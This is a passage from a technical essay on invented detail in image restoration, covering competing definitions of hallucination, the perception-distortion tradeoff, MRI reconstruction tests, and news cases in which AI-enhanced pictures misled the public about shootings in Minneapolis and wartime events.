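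The result for the ellipse is inconclusive for a different reason. PIVOT gave high values to simulated rings that were stretched, but also to many that were not, and it overestimated small amounts of stretching. So the unremarkable percentiles for M87* are not evidence that its ring is as round as the simulated ones.

Two methods that adapt the network to the measurement did not recover either feature from the M87* data. The original prior could already produce images that fit the data reasonably well, which left little error for these methods to correct. In simulations, they recovered an extra patch of light only when it was so bright that the original prior reconstructed it too.

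### Causes that produce the same outputs

PIVOT requires a known forward operator and enough access to train a new model. A tester of a commercial image generator usually has only prompts and pictures, and different causes can produce the same counts. Suppose the prompt "a doctor" produces men in 90 of 100 pictures. The table lists six possible explanations and a comparison that could test each one.

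| Possible cause | How it could lead to 90 men in 100 pictures | Comparison that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 90% of the doctors in the captioned pictures are men | Train the same network on different pictures |
| Architecture | The data contain 75% men, but the network learns common patterns more readily than rare ones | Train different networks on the same pictures |
| Sampler | The posterior gives men 75%, but the sampler favours the majority | Run another sampler with the same weights |
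| Guidance | A guidance weight of 2 raises the share from 75% to 90% | Set the weight to 1 |
| Prompt rewriting | The model always draws men, but hidden software adds "woman" to one prompt in ten | Send the prompt straight to the model |
| Fine-tuning | Later training on pictures that users liked changed a more balanced model | Compare the model before and after |

The figure for guidance assumes that the model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, and that an image of a man is three times as likely as an image of a woman to have the caption "a doctor". A guidance weight of 2 squares that factor to nine, so 90% of the images would show men. With a weight of 1, the share would be 75%.

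More pictures would make the 90% figure more precise but would not distinguish between these explanations. Changing the prompt sometimes helps. If "a doctor, exactly as written, with nothing added" produces only men, prompt rewriting becomes a more likely explanation, although the longer prompt may also affect the picture directly. Several causes can operate at once and partly cancel out. For example, guidance might exaggerate the share of men while prompt rewriting adds women.

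Even a perfect regeneration chain would not reveal where a prior comes from. Griffiths and Kalish make this point about human learners. In their analysis, a learner's prior includes everything that makes one language easier to learn than another, such as memory limits and experience in other areas. An image model's prior similarly combines the effects of the training pictures, the network's bias toward local patterns, and any later fine-tuning.

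## Invented detail in image restoration

Researchers call some of the detail that restoration programs invent "hallucination," but they define the word so differently that the same false spot can be a clear error under one definition but not count as an error under another.

### Five definitions and one false mole

Suppose an upscaler receives an average brightness of 0.6 for four pixels on somebody's cheek. The skin is smooth, so all four pixels should be 0.6, but the upscaler returns 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, which adds a small mole. These values also average 0.6, so the mole is a null-space change and the output fits the measurement perfectly.

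Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, wrote their definition for medical scanners. They split the output x̂ and the true image x into a part that the measurement determines reliably and a null-space part. Their null space also includes changes that the scanner records too weakly to recover from the noise. The hallucination map for the null space is

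h = 1(x̂_null) ⊙ (x̂_null − x_null)

The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and 1(x̂_null) is 1 where the output's null-space part is nonzero and 0 elsewhere. For the cheek, x̂_null is −0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, while x_null is zero, so the map contains exactly the mole. Calculating this map requires the true image. Bhadra and colleagues define another map, for the reliable part, that requires only the measurement.

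*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by whether they agree with the measurement. An intrinsic hallucination disagrees with the measurement, so A(x̂) ≠ A(x). An extrinsic one agrees with it but is semantically incorrect, like the mole. If the upscaler had darkened one pixel without lightening the other three, the average would have dropped to 0.525 and the mole would have been intrinsic. The paper's formula for extrinsic hallucinations also requires A⁻¹(A(x̂)) and A⁻¹(A(x)) to differ. This is impossible when A(x̂) and A(x) are equal, so only the verbal definition is usable.

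*Hallucination Score* defines hallucination partly by human perception. Restored content always counts as a hallucination if no realistic degradation could turn it into the input. Any other difference from the true picture counts only to the extent that people would see it as abnormal. An invented mole on a cheek looks normal, so it would hardly count, although a dermatologist might consider it the most important error.

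Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, distinguish visible artefacts (Type I) from plausible details that do not match the scene (Type II). Aithal and colleagues, whose model produced images with too many squares, define a hallucination as an image with practically no probability under the true distribution. By that definition, a mole wrongly added to a restored face would not be a hallucination, because many faces have moles.

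The table adds two variations: a mole that changes the average, and a real mole that the upscaler replaces with four pixels at 0.6.

| Definition | False mole, same average | False mole, different average | Real mole replaced by flat skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhadra and colleagues | Yes, in the null space | Yes, in both parts | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic, if the loss changes the meaning |
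| *Hallucination Score* | Hardly | Yes, if no realistic degradation explains it | Hardly |
| Jin and colleagues | Type II | Type II | Usually not |
| Aithal and colleagues | No | No | No |

Most of these definitions are stricter about added detail than lost detail, even though a missing tumour can harm a patient as much as a false one. Bhadra and colleagues' exemption is also fragile, because it applies only where the output's null-space part is exactly zero. If the upscaler returned 0.601, 0.599, 0.601 and 0.599 instead of flat skin, the map would contain the entire missing mole.

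### Why realistic pictures are less accurate

An upscaler could avoid adding moles that aren't there by always returning flat blocks, but its pictures would be blurred. Adding realistic detail makes a picture less accurate on average, even if the model's prior is exactly right.

If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, restoring it as 0.5 always gives a squared error of 0.25. A random draw from the posterior is correct half the time and has a squared error of 1 the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5.

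The same factor of two holds for any posterior. Let m be the posterior average, x the true image and x̂ a posterior sample. Then

E‖x̂ − x‖² = E‖x̂ − m‖² + E‖x − m‖² − 2E⟨x̂ − m, x − m⟩

Once the measurement is fixed, x̂ and x are independent draws from the same distribution, so the last term is zero and the other two are equal. The total is twice E‖x − m‖², the squared error of the posterior average. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by 3 decibels.

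With the wrong prior, the draws come from the wrong distribution. If the true posterior has average m and variance V, and the model's has average m′ and variance V′, the expected error of a sample is

V + V′ + ‖m − m′‖²

Suppose the pixel has a 90% chance of being 1, but the model's estimate is 10%. The error is then 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.82, and most of it comes from the difference between the averages.

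Blau and Michaeli proved that the conflict between accuracy and realism is more general. They define distortion as the average dissimilarity between the output and the true image, by any chosen measure. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs as a group match the distribution of natural images. If an observer sees real and restored images equally often, the best possible rate of telling them apart is

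½ + ½ d_TV(p_X, p_X̂)

Here d_TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The perception-distortion function gives the smallest possible distance between the distributions for each permitted level of distortion:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Near this limit, a program can become more accurate only by becoming less realistic, and vice versa. For example, a program could restore the pixel as a random 0 or 1 in a fraction q of cases and as 0.5 in the rest. Its average squared error would be 0.25(1 + q), and the best observer trying to tell its output from real pixels would be right with probability 1 − q/2. When q is 0, the observer is always right, because real pixels are never 0.5. Raising q to 1 leaves the observer guessing but doubles the error.

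A better measure of accuracy would not remove the conflict between accuracy and realism. Blau and Michaeli show that a measure may happen to favour realistic outputs for one restoration problem, but if the measure has a single best answer for that problem, an arbitrarily small change in the problem can mean it no longer favours them.

Outputs can be realistic in Blau and Michaeli's sense with less than twice the error of the posterior average. Suppose x follows a bell curve with variance 1, and y is x plus independent noise with variance 1. The posterior average, y/2, has an error of 0.5, and a posterior sample has an error of 1. Returning y/√2 gives outputs with the same distribution as x and an error of 2 − √2, or about 0.59. This is possible because Blau and Michaeli compare all the outputs together with natural images, rather than judging the outputs for each measurement separately. By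 their measure, a program that ignored its input and returned random photographs would also have perfect perceptual quality.

### A bound on uncertainty

In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) use a stricter criterion for perceptual quality. They compare the program's outputs with the true posterior separately for each measurement, then average the differences. Under this criterion, perfect perceptual quality requires exact posterior sampling.

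Their measure of uncertainty is entropy power:

N(X|Y) = exp(2h(X|Y)/d) / 2πe

Here h is the entropy of the true image given the measurement, and d is the number of pixel values. If the posterior is a bell curve with the same variance for every pixel and no correlations between pixels, the entropy power N equals that variance. Cohen and colleagues call N(X|Y) the inherent uncertainty of the problem. They measure a program's uncertainty by the entropy power of its error, N(X̂ − X|Y), and prove that this is at least twice the inherent uncertainty when perceptual quality is perfect.

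The factor of two follows from the entropy power inequality. When two independent random quantities are added or subtracted, the entropy power of the result is at least the sum of their entropy powers. Given the measurement, the posterior sample and the true image are independent, and each has entropy power N(X|Y).

For less realistic outputs, the lower bound is η(P) N(X|Y), where

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1)

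P is the average Rényi divergence of order ½ between the output distribution and the true posterior. The factor η falls from 2 when P is 0 towards 1 as P grows. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is more severe for larger images. However, η depends only on P/d, where d is the number of pixel values. When P is 1, η is 1.04 for a single value and 1.99 for the 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 colour image, but keeping the total divergence at 1 is a much stricter requirement for 196,608 values than for one.

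The theorem holds for any distribution and restoration task, but its measure of uncertainty is only loosely related to hallucination. Adding a constant to a random quantity doesn't change its entropy, so a program that always returned the same portrait would have the lowest possible uncertainty, even though almost every detail would be wrong. The bound can also provide no constraint. If the average of four pixels is known exactly, the possible blocks fill only three of four dimensions, so their four-dimensional entropy power is zero. The bound is twice that value, so it is also zero, even though most of the block is still unknown.

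Cohen and colleagues also show that, for an unbiased estimator, the mean squared error per pixel value is at least the uncertainty, N(X̂ − X|Y). Higher uncertainty therefore raises the minimum squared error, which gives another way to derive the perception-distortion tradeoff. In their tests of upscaling and inpainting, no method combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. The researchers could not calculate the entropy of full-size images directly, so they used an upper bound based on how the errors varied together.

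### Scans that gain or lose tumours

Perceptual quality in Blau and Michaeli's sense is a risky goal in medicine, because a set of scans can look right even if individual scans are wrong. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) warned about this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, which concerns programs that convert one kind of medical image into another. Many of these programs learn to match their outputs to the distribution of the target images. If sick patients are over- or under-represented among those images, the program may change the apparent diagnosis.

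Suppose 50% of the scans to be converted show a tumour, but only 10% of the target scans do. If the converted scans match the target distribution, the conversion must remove tumours from at least 40 of every 100 scans. If the proportions were reversed, it would have to add tumours to at least 40. When the proportions are equal, the model can match the target without adding or removing tumours, but it may still put them in the wrong patients' scans.

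CycleGAN, a popular program of this type, has a partial safeguard. It learns to convert images in both directions, and training penalises it if an image converted and then converted back differs from the original. But the program can meet this requirement by hiding information about the original in the converted image. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, reports that CycleGAN learned to do this. It also reports that pix2pix, which learns from matched pairs of images, was more stable but probably still hallucinated in some cases.

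The review suggests an extra penalty for changes in areas that experts have marked, such as tumours. The penalty can protect only features that somebody knew to mark. Cohen, Luck and Honari worried about unknown conditions as well as known ones, and recommended that doctors not interpret translated images directly.

### A network trained on adults and tested on children

Unlike a program that translates an MRI scan, one that reconstructs a scan has measurements of the patient to work from. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, the wave patterns that add up to an image. Skipping some of them makes the scan faster but leaves a null space, the set of changes to the image that would not affect the measurements. Errors there can be large. If a scanner recorded exactly every third line of frequencies, moving a bright spot by a third of the picture's height would not change the measurements.

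Bhadra and colleagues simulated a simplified scanner that recorded a third of the lines. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 images of adult brains and tested it on 69 images of adults and 69 from a study of children who had had epilepsy surgery. They compared it with the deep image prior, which had the same architecture as the U-Net, and total variation, which penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Neither of these methods needs training images.

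The table gives the median structural similarity (SSIM) to the true image in the areas with the strongest hallucinations. Identical images score 1.

| Method | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on adults | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Deep image prior | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Total variation | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The U-Net was clearly the best method on adults but lost its advantage on children. The other methods did slightly better on children than on adults, so the children's images were probably not harder to reconstruct in general, and the mismatched prior is a likely cause of the U-Net's decline. In one example, the U-Net added distinct false structures that were absent from the other two reconstructions.

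The two sets of images also came from different scanners, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of anatomy and equipment. Each method's score covers the areas highlighted in its own hallucination map, and these areas differed between methods. The procedure kept roughly the strongest 5% of values in every map, so it would have highlighted something even in a nearly perfect reconstruction.

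Bhadra and colleagues also added measurement errors that the programs did not account for. These produced a false structure in all three reconstructions of one adult brain. The structure came from the wrong forward operator, not from the prior, so it appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space hallucination map. A doctor looking at the scan could not tell which of the two had caused it.

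### Planting errors to test the detectors

To test a hallucination detector, researchers need to know where the hallucinations are in the test images. Asking experts to mark them works badly. When Kim and colleagues had two experts mark patches in 50 images, the agreement score was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore inserted errors themselves.

The researchers started with 1,450 high-quality brain images and simulated a cheaper, weaker MRI scanner by changing the contrast, shrinking the images by a factor of four and blurring them. They then restored the images with DPS, the method that corrects each denoising step to fit the measurement. To introduce an intrinsic error, they reversed this correction inside chosen patches. For an extrinsic error, they kept the correction but pushed the patch away from the true image, both in its pixels and in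 the features another network extracted. The denoiser still kept the result looking like a brain scan.

With the ordinary restorations, this gave 4,350 images. Two experts tried to tell the planted errors from ordinary restorations and were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The table shows the mean squared error inside the patches.

| Type of output | Error against the measurement | Error against the true image |
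|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restoration | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The extrinsic hallucinations fit the measurement better than the ordinary restorations did, even though their error against the true image was nearly twice as large. A rule that picks the output that best fits the measurement would therefore have picked the hallucinations.

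A more sensitive check against the input cannot solve this problem. Suppose two patients have different brains that produce the same measurement, and the program returns a picture of the first patient's brain for both. The picture is wrong for the second patient, but a detector receives the same picture and measurement in both cases, so it must give the same answer and be wrong about one of them. To do better than chance, it needs another prior, about which brain is more common.

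Kim and colleagues trained such a detector on their images. It achieved an AUROC of 91% for intrinsic errors and 77% for extrinsic ones, where guessing gives 50%. On hand-labelled outputs from three ordinary restoration networks, its AUROC was 73%. Because extrinsic errors agree with the measurement, the detector must have recognised them by what brain scans usually look like or by traces of the planting procedure. The reported tests do not cover patients with unusual anatomy, for whom the detector could flag a correct restoration and accept one that replaces the anatomy with something more typical.

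The true image removes the ambiguity, but the usual measures still did badly even with access to it. LPIPS, which is meant to track visible differences, had an AUROC of 51% for intrinsic errors and 50% for extrinsic ones. One reason is that LPIPS averages over the whole image. If one of 256 patches has an error of 1 and the rest have errors of 0.1, the average is about 0.104, almost the same as the 0.1 it would be without the bad patch.

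Kim and colleagues propose a measure called SHAFE, which gives patches with larger errors much more weight. Each weight is proportional to exp(δ/τ), where δ is the difference between the features of the restored and true patches and τ is a setting. With τ at 0.1, the same image would score about 0.97. Depending on the network used to extract the features, SHAFE reached 76 to 82% on intrinsic errors and 72 to 75% on extrinsic ones. The comparison remains valid when the restoration prior is wrong, but the feature network may still be insensitive to unfamiliar structures.

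### Using a language model to score hallucinations

*Hallucination Score* uses GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to compare an upscaled picture with the small input and the true picture. The model is instructed to ignore blur and focus on added content that changes the meaning or looks wrong. It rates the upscaled picture from 1 (significant hallucinations) to 5 (none).

The researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with ratings from 11 people for 276 outputs from three diffusion upscalers. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the average human ratings was 0.54, higher than for the other measures tested. GPT-4o's scores were about as far from the human average as individual raters' scores were. The scores are useful for comparing upscalers over many pictures, but they can still differ from human ratings on many individual pictures.

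Because the score doesn't measure blur, bicubic interpolation does best, averaging 4.67 on the main test set of 3,000 pictures. SeeSR, the upscaler that added feathers to a picture of a stone, averaged 2.99.

The researchers also wanted to train upscalers to hallucinate less, but GPT-4o was too expensive and difficult to use directly as a training signal. Instead, they rewarded the upscaler when its output and the true picture had similar features according to DINO or CLIP, two networks that represent image content. The best of these comparisons correlated at only 0.35 with the GPT-4o score across four upscalers. They also added a reward for general image quality to discourage blur.

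After 200 training steps with DINO features, SeeSR's hallucination score rose from 2.99 to 3.85, meaning its pictures contained fewer noticeable hallucinations, and its image quality rating rose slightly. But the pictures became less accurate pixel by pixel. PSNR fell from 23.68 to 23.02 dB, which means about 16% more squared error. In one version without the quality reward, the hallucination score rose further, to 4.25, but the quality rating fell by more than half. An upscaler can evidently get a good hallucination score by producing less detail.

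Both the score and the reward require the true picture, so they can be used to detect errors from a wrong prior only when that picture is available. The pixelated Doom marine has no true high-resolution picture to compare with. The extra training used ordinary photographs, so there is little reason to expect it to improve results on drawings or maps. The researchers expect plausible hallucinations to remain.

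### Making the denoiser's step more cautious

Jin and colleagues try to reduce hallucinations during restoration. They point out that in DPS and similar methods, the denoiser can introduce invented content before the program corrects the result to fit the measurement. For a linear forward operator, a direct correction towards the measurement cannot remove an error in the operator's null space, because removing it would not improve the fit. DPS calculates its correction through the denoiser, so it can change null-space details, but only in ways that the denoiser has learned to associate with the measured pixels.

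Their method, Robust Prior Update, changes the denoiser's part of each step:

1. The denoiser proposes a change to the current noisy picture.
2. The program moves a copy of the picture a short distance in the opposite direction.
3. It runs the denoiser on the copy and records the change proposed from there.
4. It applies this new change to the original noisy picture, then makes the correction towards the measurement.

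The aim is to avoid relying on a proposal that would change if the picture were slightly different. Jin and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 face photographs for each of three tasks. In the inpainting task, a square hole covered about a quarter of the picture. FID measures how far the outputs as a group are from real photographs, so lower is better. Three readers compared each pair of outputs, first without the true picture and then with it. The last two columns count the pictures for which a majority preferred the robust method, preferred DPS, or had no preference.

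| Task | PSNR, DPS / robust | FID, DPS / robust | Without true picture | With true picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | 19.72 / 20.40 | 45.44 / 50.35 | 68 / 6 / 926 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| Gaussian blur | 17.71 / 17.84 | 33.54 / 36.61 | 7 / 6 / 987 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| Motion blur | 18.56 / 18.69 | 35.90 / 39.05 | 2 / 4 / 994 | 23 / 5 / 972 |

The paper's headline figure is a 91.9% preference for the robust method in the inpainting task. This excludes the 926 of 1,000 pictures for which readers had no majority preference, so a majority preferred the robust method for only 68 pictures. For blurred faces, readers showed a clear preference only when they could see the true picture, which fits the idea that the remaining errors look plausible.

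Accuracy improved in all three tasks but FID got worse, so some of the gain may come from trading realism for accuracy (the perception-distortion tradeoff). On more varied photographs from ImageNet, the readers' preferences were too few and too evenly divided to show an advantage.

Jin and colleagues did not test a mismatched prior. Their method detects proposals that change when the picture changes slightly, but a wrong prior can produce stable proposals. If a denoiser trained on bedrooms proposes the same straight edge from every nearby starting point, the method will keep it.

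### Uncertainty maps and guarantees

A program can mark doubtful detail instead of removing it. The simplest uncertainty map shows how much each pixel varies across many posterior samples. In the cheek example, a mole that appears in only some samples would raise the variance of its pixels.

The map shows the model's uncertainty, which can be very different from its actual error. The earlier pixel has a 90% probability of being 1, but the model puts this at 10%, so its samples have a variance of 0.09. If the program returns the average of its samples, 0.1, the expected squared error is 0.73, about eight times the variance. Drawing more samples would give a more precise estimate of the variance but would not bring it closer to 0.73.

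Conformal prediction can correct for this by using calibration images, whose true versions are known. Cohen and colleagues describe it as a way to turn single estimates into ranges that contain the true value with a guaranteed probability, without retraining the model. In one version, the program takes each of 99 calibration images, divides the error at every pixel by the error it had predicted there, and records the largest ratio. It then finds the 90th smallest of the 99 ratios, q. For a new image, it multiplies every predicted error by q to get a range around each pixel's estimated value. With a probability of at least 90%, all the true pixel values lie within their ranges.

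This guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong. In the one-pixel example, the model returns 0.1 and predicts a typical error of 0.3, the square root of 0.09. The true value is usually 1, which gives a ratio of 3, so q would most likely be 3. The range then runs from −0.8 to 1, which includes both possible values. It is too wide to be informative, but it no longer understates the uncertainty.

The guarantee holds only if the new image comes from the same population as the calibration images. A range calibrated on scans of adult brains has no guaranteed coverage for children's brains. Restoring the guarantee would require complete scans of enough children, and no comparable collection exists for a unique object such as the black hole M87*.

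Even with the right population, the 90% guarantee is an average over images. If 5% of patients have unusual anatomy, the ranges could miss the true image for all of them and still meet the guarantee.

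## Generated detail used as evidence about a real scene

People sometimes enhance a picture to answer a question about a real event, such as who fired a gun or what somebody was holding. The enhanced picture can look like better evidence than the original, but the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, limits what enhancement can add.

### Why enhancement adds no information

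The scene, X, produces the measurement, Y, and the program turns Y into an enhanced picture, Z. If the program receives nothing about this scene except Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. The proof counts the information that Y and Z together contain about X in two different orders:

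I(X; Y) + I(X; Z|Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y|Z)

The second term on the left is the information Z adds for someone who already has Y. It is zero because, once Y is fixed, the output depends only on the program's weights and random noise, neither of which depends on this scene. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

Suppose a character on a number plate is equally likely to be a B or an 8, and the blurred picture resembles the right one 75% of the time. Identifying the character takes 1 bit of information, and the blurred picture provides 0.19 bits. A program that always draws the character the blur resembles more keeps all 0.19 bits. A program that samples from the posterior draws that character 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. Its drawing is right in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases and provides only 0.05 bits, so its sharp picture is worse evidence than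 the blurred one.

The inequality assumes that the program has no other source of information about the scene. That assumption fails when a phone adds craters to a photo of the moon, because the detail can come from other pictures of the same moon. Training data cannot include pictures of something that happened on a street an hour ago. It may include photographs of a person who was there, but a program could use those only by recognising the person, and it might mistake them for someone else.

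### What a model can add for the viewer

One defence of enhancement is that viewers don't extract all the information in a picture. Suppose an untrained viewer reads the blurred plate correctly 60% of the time. A program that has learned from thousands of blurred plates draws the likelier character, and a viewer who copies it down is right 75% of the time. The extra accuracy comes from information that was already in the blur, so it is consistent with the inequality.

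Baker and Kanade noted in 2000 that enlarging a picture of a face adds no new information, and concluded that a recognition program could in theory work as well on the small picture as on the large one. Enlargement would still spare developers from dealing with low resolution. Baker and Kanade had not had time to test whether enlargement improved automatic recognition, and they did not test their prediction that it would make people feel more confident about recognising a face.

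Greater confidence is useful only if accuracy also rises, and a viewer who copies the sharp character the program produces is still wrong a quarter of the time.

The benefit also depends on the prior. If the program learned from plates that always have a digit in that position, it may draw an 8 whatever the blur looks like, and its output then contains no information about the character.

### Counting the same evidence twice

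An enhanced picture is an inference from the original, so it doesn't count as a second observation. Suppose a blurred character on a number plate looks like an 8, and the odds are 3 to 1 that it is one. An investigator enhances the picture, sees a crisp 8, and multiplies the odds by 3 to get 9 to 1. The odds should have stayed at 3 to 1, because given the blurred picture, the enhanced one is equally likely to show a crisp 8 whichever character was on the plate.

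Repeating the enhancement can make this mistake much larger. Ten posterior samples give only a rough estimate of the 75% probability of an 8 that the blur already implied. If eight samples show an 8 and two show a B, an investigator who treats them as independent readings wrongly multiplies the odds of an 8 by 3⁸/3² = 729.

Unlike generated detail, other frames from the same video add evidence about the scene, because each one is a new measurement. Baker and Kanade also combined three 12 by 16 pixel pictures of a face, shifted by fractions of a pixel, into one 96 by 128 pixel image. Each shifted picture averages slightly different parts of the face, so together they constrain the result more than any one of them does. A second camera at another angle can add even more information.

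### The masked officer in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Eyewitness videos showed him wearing a mask, but within hours pictures of him without it were circulating online. In *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Brumfiel (2026) writes that the pictures appeared to come from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users asked it to "unmask" the officer.

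The original frame showed the agent's clothes, his posture and the part of his face that the mask left uncovered. Grok had to fill in the large area behind the mask, and as with the holes in pictures of churches, the content came mostly from the prior. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions, including some in which the man was smiling. The mask hid whether he was smiling, so the generator added that expression.

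Many people believed the picture showed the officer's face, and it spread with the name Steve Grove. Brumfiel could not establish where the name came from, so it is unclear whether anyone had matched the generated face to a real one. At least two men with that name, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of public anger. One owns a gun shop in Missouri and told Tuquero he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal. The other is the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

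According to Tuquero, the gun shop owner resembles the generated face. This would be weak evidence even if we did not know where he was that day, because a plausible face will resemble some real people whoever it is supposed to show. News organisations identified a different man as the officer. Vice President JD Vance had said that a car dragged the officer in an earlier incident, and the details matched a court filing that named this man. Unlike the generated face, the filing was a separate source of information.

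### A phone that looked like a gun

Later that month, federal immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. A grainy frame from a real video showed him falling to his knees beside officers, with an object in his hand. Briceño (2026) reports in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* that videos from several angles show the object was a phone.

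Somebody altered the frame with Google's Gemini, possibly by asking it to enhance the picture. In the altered version, the object resembles a handgun. Thompson (2026) points out in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti* that the picture has crisp detail where the original was indistinct, and that one officer has no head or hands. Briceño adds that a rifle is partly sunk into the ground and that the bare, grainy asphalt does not match the dirt and snow on the real road.

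Some viewers concluded that Pretti was holding a weapon when the officers shot him. A retired US general shared the picture. The Department of Homeland Security had said that Pretti approached the officers with a handgun, so the picture seemed to support the official account. He did have a gun, but news organisations that examined authenticated footage reported that an officer removed it from a holster on his belt. The fact that he had a gun therefore does not confirm what the picture shows in his hand.

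The Peninsula, a newspaper in Qatar, carried a report by the news agency AFP that Senator Durbin's office had used the picture on the floor of the US Senate. The office later said its staff had not realised that the picture was edited.

In the generated picture, an officer has no head and a phone has become a gun. The missing head was a sign that the picture was unreliable, but people missed it. The gun doesn't look like an error because guns are common in pictures of armed officers. A better generator might draw every head correctly and still turn the phone into a gun. If an object covers only a few blurred pixels, a phone and a gun can fit them about equally well, and the model's prior then determines which one it draws. The prompt could also affect the result. Without the prompt and some repeated runs, nobody can tell whether the gun came from the prior or the prompt.

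### A more handsome portrait

Another altered picture was made from Pretti's official portrait from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where he worked. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets*, the available copy was a photograph of a photograph, which explains its poor quality. An unknown person ran it through an AI model. The new version had broader shoulders, more tanned skin, a less prominent nose and garbled embroidery on the shirt.

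The US news channel MS NOW broadcast this version, and the *Daily Mail* and *International Business Times* published it. The podcaster Joe Rogan and other critics accused MS NOW of making Pretti look more handsome, and Rogan said the aim was to win sympathy for Pretti. A spokesperson told Snopes, a fact-checking site, that the channel had used the picture without knowing somebody had altered it. Fox News reports that MS NOW later re-edited the segment on YouTube and added a note about the "AI-enhanced image".

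The critics inferred a motive from changes that a general-purpose model can make without being asked. According to PetaPixel, such a model uses the old picture and the request as a prompt to create a new picture, and tends to make people better-looking. The broader shoulders were a large enough change that comparing the new picture with the original at the same size could have revealed them.

### Real events in altered pictures

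During the war that followed US and Israeli attacks on Iran, AFP investigated a sharp picture of a US pilot kneeling in front of a local man in Kuwait. The pilot appeared to have four fingers on each hand, and the picture contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn published AFP's report in March 2026.

The encounter in the picture was real, though it would have been easy to conclude that it was invented. AFP found an earlier, blurry version that matched exactly except for the detail that the enhancement had added to the pilot's face. AFP's verification tools classified the earlier version as real. A video showed the same scene, satellite images confirmed the location, and there were reports from that day that Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three US warplanes. A watermark can show that a tool made or edited a picture,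 but not how much of the picture the tool generated.

A second picture, also with Google's watermark, showed a huge fire near the airport in Erbil, Iraq, after Iranian strikes. The original showed a much smaller fire, a smaller column of smoke and duller colours. Viewers of the altered version would have overestimated the damage, even though the fire was real. As with the lakes that disappeared from the upscaled map, this change replaced something the original had recorded. It is unclear from AFP's report whether a user asked for a larger fire or the tool produced one unprompted.

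Evangelos Kanoulas, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP that enhancement can make a crowd look larger or facial expressions more intense. He also warned that such pictures lead people to doubt authentic ones.

Police in League City, Texas, made a similar mistake with the booking photograph of a woman arrested on suspicion of organised retail theft. The photograph was blurry, so they sharpened it with a design program that had AI features, then published the result in a press release and on social media, according to Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny*. The police said they had not meant to change her appearance. After questions from the public, the department said it would review its use of AI, for which it had no formal policy.

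Intentions don't determine which details a model adds. A published mugshot is meant to show what a particular person looks like, so added detail can be harmful even if it looks natural. The department also plans to make sure officers take clear photographs in the first place, which is a better remedy because a second photograph of the woman would have been a new measurement of her appearance.

### Blurred faces can still identify people

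Despite these cases, it is dangerous to rely on blurring to protect a person's identity. In the opinion article *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, anlen and Ivens (2026) warn fellow human rights workers that blurring and pixelation degrade information without removing all of it. They ran a published photograph of two children with blurred faces through commercial refocusing tools, which produced plausible faces. The test does not show that these were the children's real faces, but anlen and Ivens point out that even an inaccurate face can suggest someone's age, gender or ethnicity and so narrow the search for that person.

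The image analyst Hany Farid recounted a case from nearly 20 years ago in which a criminal posted photographs of himself with his face twisted into a spiral. Investigators reversed the twist in Photoshop, identified him and arrested him. This was possible because a spiral mostly moves pixels around instead of averaging them, so its null space is small. Anyone who knows the forward operator can undo most of the twist without a learned prior.

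Many different images look the same once pixelated, but a pixelated image can still hold enough information to pick someone from a list. Suppose a program has reduced a face to an 8 by 8 grid of grey values between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. An investigator has photographs of 1,000 people, one of whom is the person in the picture. The investigator pixelates every photograph in the same way and looks for the closest grid.

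Suppose each wrong person's grid differs from the right one by 0.05 in all 64 values. The distance between the two grids is then √64 × 0.05 = 0.4, or eight standard deviations of the noise. The wrong person fits better only if the noise along the line between the grids exceeds half that distance, or four standard deviations. The probability of this is about 1 in 32,000. With 999 wrong people, the chance that any of them fits better is at most about 3%.

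Generating a portrait from the same grid is much harder than picking the right person from a list. A grey portrait of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values, and the grid determines only 64 averages, so the model's prior has to supply the rest. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely people takes only about 10 bits of information. The grid can therefore be enough to identify someone on a list even when every portrait generated from it looks like someone else.

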